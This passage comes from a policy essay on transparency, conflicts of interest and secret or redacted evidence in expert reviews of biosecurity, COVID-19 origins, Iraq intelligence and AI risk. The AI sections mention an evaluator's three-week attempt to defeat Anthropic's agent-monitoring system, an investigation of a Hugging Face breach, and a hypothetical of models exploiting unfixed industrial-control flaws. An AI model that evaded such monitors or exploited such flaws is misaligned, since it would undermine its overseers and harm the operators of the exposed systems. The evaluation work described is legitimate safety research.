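The board must also follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which a judge later applied to Eric Schmidt's commission on AI. Under the charter, HHS must give public notice of every meeting and keep it open unless the health secretary closes it for a reason the law allows. NIH's *Notice of Meeting* (2011) announced an ordinary meeting on 23 June 2011 five weeks ahead, on 18 May. When officials close a meeting, they must still write a report that lists the members, dates and places, and summarizes the board's activities and recommendations. The public can inspect the board's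 records, subject to the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

Secrecy therefore requires a formal decision by a named official, and the law guarantees some public record of it, though not much detail. NIH's web page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists 28 meetings but omits the board's most contested one, in March 2012, perhaps because NIH lists only meetings with an open session.

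The government's power to choose the members then became an issue. The page lists no meetings between November 2012 and October 2014. Begley and Morgan (2014) reported for Reuters that on a Sunday night in July 2014, NIH told some long-serving members by email that a new slate would replace them. One critic asked why the government was dismissing nearly half the panel at that point. NIH answered that advisory committees routinely rotate their members and that it had already renewed these members' terms several times. This explanation is reasonable, but NIH would not have needed to give it if the members had served fixed terms that it could not extend.

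### The contractor's study of gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The pause covered work that officials expected to make influenza or two kinds of coronavirus more transmissible or more harmful. The government asked the NSABB for advice on judging such projects, and NIH commissioned a separate study of their risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland.

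NIH probably wanted an outside firm because it had paid for research of this kind, and the scientists who knew the work best would have been assessing their own field. The board's part-time members could also hardly have written a study of about a thousand pages.

NIH publicly invited offers for the study in *Conducting Risk and Benefit Analysis on Gain-of Function Research* (2014), a notice of 24 December that included the statement of work and the criteria for judging bids. The UK government's contracts with Mila, by contrast, involved no competition. In May 2015 NSABB published its *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), which covered the principles to follow, the kinds of risk and benefit to consider and the scenarios to include, so anyone could later compare the finished study with what the board had asked for.

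The word "independent" needs the same care here as in the AI reviews. In a draft report, the NSABB (2016) called Gryphon's work an "independent assessment", and the summary of the board's May meeting called the firm an "independent contractor". According to the draft, the board's framework guided NIH in overseeing the firm. Gryphon was separate from the laboratories and the board, but NIH selected, paid and supervised it, and also funded the research under review.

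Gryphon also needed help from people with a stake in the research. Meyer and Casagrande (2016) report in *Additional Interview Data* that the firm interviewed 86 people, including students, postdoctoral researchers and senior scientists who worked on the viruses in question. Others came from government, industry and different fields of research. Gryphon could hardly have left out the virus researchers, who knew most about the purpose of the experiments and whether safer methods would work. They were sources for the study but did not write it. Gryphon later published interview material that it had not used directly in the main study.

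The firm also published other material from the review. The biodefence newsletter Pandora Report hosts an archive, *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2024), which holds the draft final report, its bibliographies, supplements on particular subjects and presentations from different stages of the work, including one on gaps in the analysis. Because the firm published its calculations and sources, outsiders could dispute individual numbers as well as conclusions.

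Within weeks, Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, wrote *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015), working largely from Gryphon's own figures on laboratory accidents. He covered only one chapter because he had less than a month before a "soft" deadline of 31 December and thought it nearly impossible for anyone to follow the whole analysis in that time. Publishing the thousand-page report made the review transparent in principle, but it came out just before Christmas, and few people will have read it closely before the board discussed it on 7 January.

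The board did invite criticism at that meeting, asking discussants whether Gryphon's assumptions were sound and whether the study overstated or understated any risk or benefit (NSABB, *All Session I Presentations*, 2016). The discussants included Kanta Subbarao of NIH and David Relman of Stanford University. Critics who missed the December deadline had other chances to comment. The National Academies held a public symposium on gain-of-function research in March (summarised in Millett, Husbands and colleagues, *Gain-of-Function Research*, 2016). The board adopted its final advice only in May, and officials kept accepting public comments after that.

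Some critics distrusted the firm because it was a contractor. A social-media thread, *Gryphon Scientific*, subtitled "The Customer is Always Right", cites an earlier project, a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas. A 2010 report had put the risk of an escape over 50 years at 70%. A revised report in 2012, on which Gryphon also worked, put it at about 0.1%. A drop that large needs an explanation, but it could have come from a changed design or better data as well as from a wish to please the client, and it is not evidence that anyone slanted the later study.

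The published record offers a more useful test of that suspicion. A firm that wanted to reassure its client could have overstated the certainty of its estimates. Instead, a year later, two members of Gryphon's staff drew attention to a weakness in the evidence behind their own report. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) used their experience of the study to argue for more basic research on preventing laboratory accidents, though they may have hoped to win some of that work.

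### The search for the origins of COVID-19

The study of gain-of-function research examined possible future accidents. In 2021, reviewers had to consider whether a laboratory accident had already caused a pandemic, and many of the relevant experts had ties to the laboratory in question.

The best-known case was that of Peter Daszak, president of EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit that had passed NIH grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. In early 2021 he was one of 17 international experts who worked with 17 Chinese experts on a joint study that WHO had arranged with China. They reported in March that a laboratory incident was "extremely unlikely". WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, responded that the team had not examined that possibility extensively enough and that its members had described difficulty getting raw data.

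Daszak's organisation had a lot to lose if the virus had come from its partner's laboratory. Under the IPCC's definition, this is at least a potential conflict of interest, whatever Daszak believed. He defended his place on the team to the broadcaster CBS, arguing that a study of coronaviruses in China should involve the people who know most about them. This is a fair argument for interviewing him at length, but a weaker one for letting him help judge how likely a laboratory accident was. He could have recused himself from that question and still worked on the others.

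He also chaired a task force on the virus's origins for a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*, not a government. In February 2020 he and 26 other scientists had published a statement in the journal condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin, and had declared no competing interests. In June 2021 the journal invited them to reconsider their declarations, and Daszak supplied a much longer one, which described EcoHealth Alliance's work in China and stated that the Chinese government had not funded it. He stepped back from the task force that month. In September the commission's chair, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, disbanded the task force and told the Wall Street Journal that he was concerned about its links to EcoHealth Alliance, since other members had also worked with the organisation.

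Replacing the chair had not been enough because other members shared the conflict. This is a risk in any small field whose leading experts work together. Anyone who assesses declarations one at a time may approve every member and still end up with a panel in which most members depend on the same organisation.

WHO invited public comments on the proposed members of its permanent advisory group on the origins of new pathogens and published their declared interests. The 27-member group issued its main report on COVID-19 on 27 June 2025. It concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to a virus that had come from animals, but the group could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident.

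The report is a good model for dealing with evidence that a review cannot get. The group said it had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about research and safety in the city's laboratories. It had also asked for governments' intelligence on the question and had not received it. In a policy paper that April, China had said that it had shared what it knew and that the search should move to other countries. Readers can compare the list of requests with China's statement and see which of the group's conclusions might change if the material turned up.

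One member of the group resigned that week, and three others asked to have their names taken off the report. This shows readers that the disagreement was serious, but they learn less from it than from the reasoned minority view that the NSABB had printed in 2012.

Intelligence agencies had access to secret evidence that WHO's group lacked. In August 2021 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence released a summary of what the agencies thought:

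- Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, leaned towards natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence.
- One agency leaned towards a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence.
- Analysts at three agencies could not choose between the two explanations.

Low confidence means that the information is scant, questionable or fragmented, or that analysts can't draw solid conclusions from it. Officials released a longer version explaining the agencies' reasoning in October 2021, and a further report in June 2023, after Congress passed a law requiring disclosure. A Senate committee later reprinted documents from both rounds in a hearing record, *Senate Hearing 118-376*.

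By 2023 the summary named the FBI and the Department of Energy as the two agencies that favoured a laboratory incident, for different reasons, and the CIA as one of two that were undecided. In January 2025 the CIA also came to favour a laboratory incident, with low confidence. Because the agencies had published their positions with confidence levels, outsiders could see which agency had changed its position and how confident it was. A headline that the CIA "believes" in a laboratory leak is easy to correct if the CIA's own statement includes the words "low confidence".

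Outsiders could not check whether the secret evidence justified those levels, or whether two agencies that agreed were relying on the same source. An independent scientist with a clearance could have looked into this. The NSABB's members heard a classified briefing in March 2012 but could tell the public little about it. The charter approved days later required all of them to hold clearances at the level of Secret or higher, though the 2024 charter has no such requirement. WHO's group consisted of experts from many countries, and no government was likely to clear them all. The group could describe its evidence openly but had none of the secret evidence. The best arrangement would be for a few cleared experts to see the evidence and then publish how far they think it supports the stated conclusion.

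### The advisory board since 2024

The NSABB still exists on paper. Congress put it into law in December 2022, and the U.S. Code's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* requires the health secretary to maintain the board. In January 2025, HHS named Rachel Levinson of Arizona State University to succeed Gerald Parker, who had led the board since before 2022, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025).

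As of 1 September 2026, NIH's page listed five voting members out of a possible 25, compared with 16 in 2022. Three would be enough for a quorum. The most recent meeting listed was in November 2024. The charter on the page dates from April 2024 and was due to expire after two years unless HHS renewed it. The page shows no renewal. The 2012 charter estimated four full-time staff at a cost of $388,334 a year, while the 2024 charter estimated a fifth of one person's time, at $43,539.

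For the board's latest assignment, the government asked it how to assess and reduce the risks of computer models and datasets that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, including how to test AI models for these risks and how to share results responsibly. With five members and almost no staff, the board could not do this properly.

HHS's own reviews of individual projects are also hard for outsiders to examine. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the audit agency of Congress, found that the department does not always share key information about how it assesses and reduces risks. In 2023, GAO had recommended that HHS tell the public more about the composition and expertise of its review teams. HHS had not done so by December 2025, although some officials told GAO they favoured sharing general information.

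A new policy would give much of the review work to a different body. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that it classes as dangerous. It gave agencies 90 days to set up one "independent third-party review body" for projects that might fall into that class. The policy doesn't mention the NSABB.

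The new body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly every year on its recommendations, leaving out anything that would compromise national security or confidential business information. Intelligence and defence agencies must have a chance to share what they know with it. These requirements call for more openness than the confidential reviews that the auditors criticised, but the funding agencies create the body and its members include officials, so the term "third-party" overstates its independence.

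The requirement to confirm that members have no conflicts could also backfire. People who study dangerous pathogens usually have grants, colleagues and former students in the same field. A body that excludes all of them will lack expertise, but if it includes some, officials will be tempted to define a conflict narrowly enough to report that there are none. The public would learn more if the policy required each member to list their relevant ties and the cases they had recused themselves from.

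## Secret and confidential evidence in reviews of AI risk

The new US body for reviewing dangerous biology may leave out of its public reports anything that would compromise national security, as well as confidential business information. Reviewers of AI risk have to deal with both, and with information hazards. People often call all three "sensitive", but who decides to withhold material, and why they might withhold too much, depends on which kind it is.

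| Reason to withhold | Who decides | Who can check the decision | How someone could abuse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | Officials with legal authority to classify | Other officials, courts and some legislators | Hiding mistakes, or releasing only the secrets that support a policy |
| Commercial confidentiality | The company, usually through a contract | Often nobody, unless a law compels disclosure | Hiding a bad test result among trade secrets |
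| Information hazard | Whoever holds the information, such as a scientist, a journal or a company | Other experts, if the holder lets them look | Exaggerating the danger to avoid criticism |

President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification forbade US officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Companies have no comparable rule for their own secrets. In its October update on evaluators, Anthropic gave two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

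The same evidence can be both commercially sensitive and dangerous to release. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, told a House of Commons committee that the company had withheld material because it was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other AI developers. Speeding up other developers is an information hazard if faster development elsewhere is dangerous, but a commercial concern if the only effect is that Anthropic loses its lead. A review should ask why each item is being withheld, because a trade secret deserves less protection than instructions for an attack when the public has a strong interest in the answer.

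### Two readings of the 2024 principles

Only principle 3 of the principles for the International AI Safety Report mentions secrecy. It allows an exception to openness about the process for government confidentiality and classification. Principle 7, which covers sources and contributors' interests, has no such exception.

On a strict reading, the duty in principle 7 is unconditional, because the UK government wrote only one exception and did not apply it to that duty. Writers who wanted to use a classified document would have to tell readers that it exists and roughly what it is, or drop the finding that relies on it. An expert who secretly advises an intelligence agency would have to disclose the role or decline to serve.

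On a looser reading, choosing sources is part of the process, so the exception in principle 3 covers them too. Supporters of this reading could add that a list of principles can't override secrecy law. But then a published finding could depend on a classified source without the text showing it, and readers could not conclude from a reference list of public documents that the writers had used nothing else.

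The strict reading seems better. Paragraph 2 of the same document describes the reports as syntheses of "scientific literature", and under principle 10, authors should acknowledge the limits of their evidence, which is hard to do for a source they can't mention. The strict reading would still let them use unpublished sources, because they can be transparent about a source without publishing it, by describing where it came from and what is wrong with it. They would have to leave out only sources whose very existence is secret.

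Under either reading, the exception covers only government confidentiality, so a developer that shows the writers an internal test can't use it to keep the source of a finding out of the report. This hardly mattered for the interim report, because Bengio had excluded companies from it. It matters more now that 18 companies comment on drafts, since a comment can easily contain a confidential fact.

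### The UN Panel's non-military remit

The UN Panel is less likely to face problems with classified evidence. The UN General Assembly asked it to synthesise "existing research", and states narrowed its subject during the negotiations. An early draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only in describing an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. By 17 July, the draft limited the Panel's own work to that domain and excluded AI for military purposes. Telecomlive's *UN Resolution on AI Governance* describes the adopted version as "focused exclusively on non-military applications".

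The Panel's remit excludes military AI, so its silence on that subject isn't evidence that the risk is low. The remit doesn't restrict the Panel's sources. A spy agency may have secret evidence about criminals who use AI to hack hospitals, which is a civilian matter and within the remit. But the Panel's 40 members come from at least 20 countries, including China and Russia, and no government would clear them all to read that evidence. In practice, the Panel has to rely on open sources.

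### Using only published evidence

The interim International AI Safety Report used only published sources, so readers did not have to take any secret evidence on trust. How much a review misses by using this method depends on how much the unpublished evidence differs from the published evidence, and in 2026 the two differed a good deal.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview,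 and no other change of pace. The unreleased models made that argument untenable, and including the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up on a combined benchmark score from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A careful reviewer who used only the scores of released models could therefore have reported a one-off jump.

A published document can also rely on secret evidence. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the April jump, quotes Anthropic's explanation that human researchers, not AI, had produced the gains the company could identify. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved and called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". A review could cite this explanation from an open source, but its readers couldn't check the interviews.

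Counting redactions would not show how much a report relies on private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, notes no specific redactions that the evaluators had been asked to comment on. Yet Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring and a staff survey, none of which outsiders could see. A review that uses only published sources should mark the sources whose main evidence is private, much as the International AI Safety Report marks industry-affiliated references.

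### Classified annexes and public summaries

Reviewers can put secret evidence in a classified annex, which only people with clearance receive. President George W. Bush's commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, published a report of about 600 pages in March 2005 but kept its findings on Iran and North Korea for the classified version.

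A classified annex gives officials the details they need to act, but the public can't check whether it supports the main text. An international review would also have to decide which governments could read the annex. If the UK attached one to the International AI Safety Report, most of the countries that nominate experts might be supporting conclusions based on evidence they had never seen.

Governments can instead publish a summary that leaves out the secret details but states how confident the analysts are, as the US did with its agencies' views on the origins of COVID-19. This fails if the editors also remove the analysts' doubts, as happened in Washington and London before the invasion of Iraq.

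In October 2002 US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and, within days, released a public white paper on the same subject. The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2004) compared the two in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*. In the classified estimate, the agencies wrote "we judge" before the claim that Iraq had continued its programmes, but in the white paper they stated the claim as a fact. They also admitted in the classified estimate that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's stockpile of chemical weapons. The white paper omitted this admission but kept an estimate of the stockpile's size. It also left out the view of US Air Force intelligence that Iraq was developing drones mainly for reconnaissance and not to spread biological weapons.

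The British government's dossier of September 2002 claimed that Iraq could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) concluded that the dossier had not made analysts' warnings about thin intelligence clear enough. It also concluded that the dossier should not have included the 45-minute claim without explaining that analysts believed it referred to short-range battlefield munitions. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

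Publishing these caveats would have revealed almost nothing about secret sources or methods. Before release, someone who has read the classified version should therefore compare it with the public version sentence by sentence, and ask for a reason wherever the public version omits a caveat.

A similar but much smaller case occurred at Anthropic in August 2026. In the public version of its risk report, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold overall. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

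The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it omitted the uncertainty around that estimate. The uncertainty mattered, and disclosing it would not have helped competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

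### Outsiders who read and report

A government can clear a few independent people to read the secret evidence and publish their conclusions. The UK did this for the *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) by David Anderson, then its independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. Ministers wanted a law that would let the security services collect data in bulk. Anderson and three cleared colleagues examined internal documents and about 60 case studies from the services. They found that the services had proved an operational case for three of the four powers under review, but not yet for bulk hacking of devices.

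Because Anderson distinguished between the powers, readers could see that he had not simply approved everything. But they had to trust his reading of the cases. One of his colleagues had worked for GCHQ, the intelligence agency that used some of the powers, which was both useful experience and an interest.

AI companies have begun to give evaluators similar access by contract. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication can't replace such access, since many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation,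 spent six days at OpenAI investigating the breach of Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The UN Panel's September brief used METR's investigation as a source, so the brief's readers depended on the Panel's account of an investigation that had serious limits. A review that uses such an investigation should tell its readers what the investigators asked for and did not get.

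The access also depends on the company's goodwill. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anderson needed the government's cooperation too, but ministers had a strong reason to give it because the opposition had pressed for the review while Parliament was debating the bill. An evaluator invited by a company has much less leverage unless a law or a regulator backs it.

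### Anonymous results

An organisation that tests many companies' models can publish the results without naming the models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute drew on tests of more than 30 models and presented the findings mainly as trends across them. This let the institute use what it had learned under confidential agreements to tell the public where the technology was heading.

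There are so few leading developers that readers can sometimes guess whose model produced a striking result, so anonymity may protect companies less than they expect. It also stops readers from comparing a result with the company's own claims about the same model. If one developer's safeguards are much weaker than the rest, an average can hide the difference. Anonymous and averaged results are therefore better evidence about the field as a whole than about whether a particular system is safe.

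### What METR could not publish

For METR's November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that the company had done so and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. The evaluators had used the same or a similar arrangement before, and the amount redacted had varied a lot.

The table draws on a comment by Sato of METR about an earlier evaluation; METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies; and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

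| METR's work | What is missing | Effect, according to METR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | Details of a checklist, some extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report | None on the conclusions |
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Items that the report points out | Nothing else missing was important to the conclusions |
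| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Nothing | None, apart from minor changes after the company's comments |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Readers must rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal" |

METR's November warning is informative because METR has reported small losses as small. Readers would learn very little from an evaluator that attached the same warning to everything.

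In October, Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues altogether, a broader power than the result suggests. Readers see only the reviews that are published, so they can't be sure that a company with such a veto has never used it. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would control the text, so the company couldn't remove findings because they were unfavourable.

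METR's November assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR worked with internal benchmark scores, training metrics and staff interviews from mid-August to late October. The company could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

In the figures left unredacted, METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A sceptic could therefore defend a very small acceleration on the public benchmark evidence alone. METR settled on about twice the old rate partly because of material that readers can't see. It also subjectively estimated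 AI's share of the increase at roughly 80%, but Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because other laboratories could learn from the details how to go faster. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He suggested that the US Congress demand the full version.

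Liam Byrne, who had questioned the government about Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic, requested the complete report on behalf of a British committee on 27 November. White refused on 4 December, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied that day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that good reasons for not publishing something do not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

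Byrne's distinction is right. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to one outside group, so it can't believe that no outsider should see it. The company could reasonably worry about leaks, and most MPs would struggle to interpret training metrics. Anthropic could address both problems by letting a technical adviser to the committee read the report at the company's London office.

Any account of the evidence should also cover METR's interests. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR accepts no payment for its assessments but that AI companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its funders include the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. If the International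 AI Safety Report cites METR, it is citing an evaluator funded by the institute that hosts the report's secretariat. Readers should be able to learn of this link without looking up METR's donors, though it is no reason to doubt METR's findings.

### How intelligence analysts describe a source

Intelligence analysts routinely have to tell readers how good a source is without identifying it. US Intelligence Community Directive 206 (2007) requires them to cite and describe the sources behind their reports. Directive 203 lists what may affect a source's credibility, including its access to the facts, its motives, possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deliberate deception. An analyst might describe a source as "an engineer with direct access to the programme, who has been accurate before but wants help to emigrate", which is more useful to most readers than a name.

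Directive 203 also encourages a short statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and on which sources matter most to the conclusions. Such a statement would have helped in 2002. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons depended mainly on one Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom US agencies had barely been able to question. He later admitted he had made the story up.

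British analysts use a "probability yardstick" to describe how likely something is:

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The gaps between the yardstick's ranges discourage arguments about whether something is 77% or 79% likely. The yardstick doesn't measure the quality of the evidence. An analyst may judge an event likely from one doubtful source, so she needs to state her confidence separately.

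### A worked entry

A hypothetical review might claim that some unreleased AI models can find and exploit new flaws in industrial control software without human help. A developer has shown the review team an internal report in which its model succeeded in 14 of 20 trials. Naming the software would help attackers because some of the flaws remain unfixed, and the developer doesn't want to be named.

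The writers could simply state that "recent evidence indicates" such an ability, but readers would probably assume that the evidence was an ordinary published study. They could instead publish this:

| Heading | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | It is likely (55–75%) that at least one unreleased model can do this. Our confidence is moderate. |
| Type of source | An unpublished company report on 20 trials |
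| Who produced it | Staff of the company that built the model |
| Who saw it | Two of our writers, whom the chair chose, read the full report. Staff of a government institute watched four trials. |
| Interests | The company sells cybersecurity services, and stricter rules could also cost it money. One of the two writers advised a competitor until last year. The other declared no ties to AI companies. |
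| What we withhold | The software and the methods, as an information hazard, with which the institute agrees. The company's name, at its request, for commercial reasons. |
| Main weakness | Some of the flaws may have appeared in the model's training data, so they may not have been new to it. |
| Without this source | Published tests of released models support only a "realistic possibility". |
| Next check | We will name the software after its makers fix the flaws, or explain by 1 June why we have not. |

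Fourteen successes would justify a stronger word than "likely" if there were no doubt about the training data. The company has opposing interests, so the entry lists both and leaves readers to weigh them. The writers also give separate reasons for hiding the software and for hiding the company's identity, so readers can accept the first and still object to the second.

The line about what remains without the source is probably the most valuable, because it shows how much the writers are asking readers to take on trust. METR (2026) similarly separated its conclusion from the report's evidence in its original review of Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low, but found that the report's evidence didn't establish this. Among other problems, the staff survey was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing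 answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on evidence that had come out later, including its own tests.

### Manipulation or missing evidence

A company could fill in every line of such an entry truthfully and still mislead people. The 20 trials might be the most impressive of 200, or the least alarming, and the two writers might soften their account to be invited back. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish enough for other scientists to form their own views. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they would not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on every difficult question. A company would then find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

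Cotra, who works at METR, acknowledges that complete openness isn't possible. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, for instance, described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR published the assessment that lacked most of the best evidence. This shows that an evaluator that believes in open evidence may still have to choose between publishing a heavily redacted report and publishing none. It doesn't refute Cotra's argument, since she had allowed for redactions and METR disclosed that the evidence was missing.

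Companies can also manipulate reviews that use only open sources, because they choose what to publish. A company can release a reassuring test and withhold a worrying one, and reviewers who see only published material will not find out. Such reviews may also be months late. A blanket ban on secret evidence therefore seems worse than a strict limit on what that evidence can support.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the safety claims authors can make at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should depend on who can check their evidence. If authors publish everything that others need to repeat a test, they could make an ordinary scientific claim. If publication would be dangerous but a confidential panel or approved auditors can examine the material, they could make a strong but qualified claim.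 If nobody independent can examine it, they could mention the result as context, but not use it to show that a model is below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate.

Commissioned reviews could adopt the same rule with few changes. METR's finding of a twofold acceleration would nearly fit the middle category, since independent people had examined the private evidence. It would fall short because Anthropic had invited METR and could refuse its requests, whereas Vishwarupe and colleagues want the conference to appoint the panel or approve the auditors. A review that wanted to make the finding one of its main conclusions should ask Anthropic to show the redacted material to a reader the review chooses.

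The rule gives companies a reason to cooperate when they have good news, because a developer that wants a review to report that its safeguards work has to let somebody check them. It does much less to bring out alarming results, since a developer can keep quiet about them and reviewers can't discount evidence they have never heard of. Reviewers would reliably see that evidence only if developers were obliged to disclose it and a regulator or legislature could enforce the obligation.
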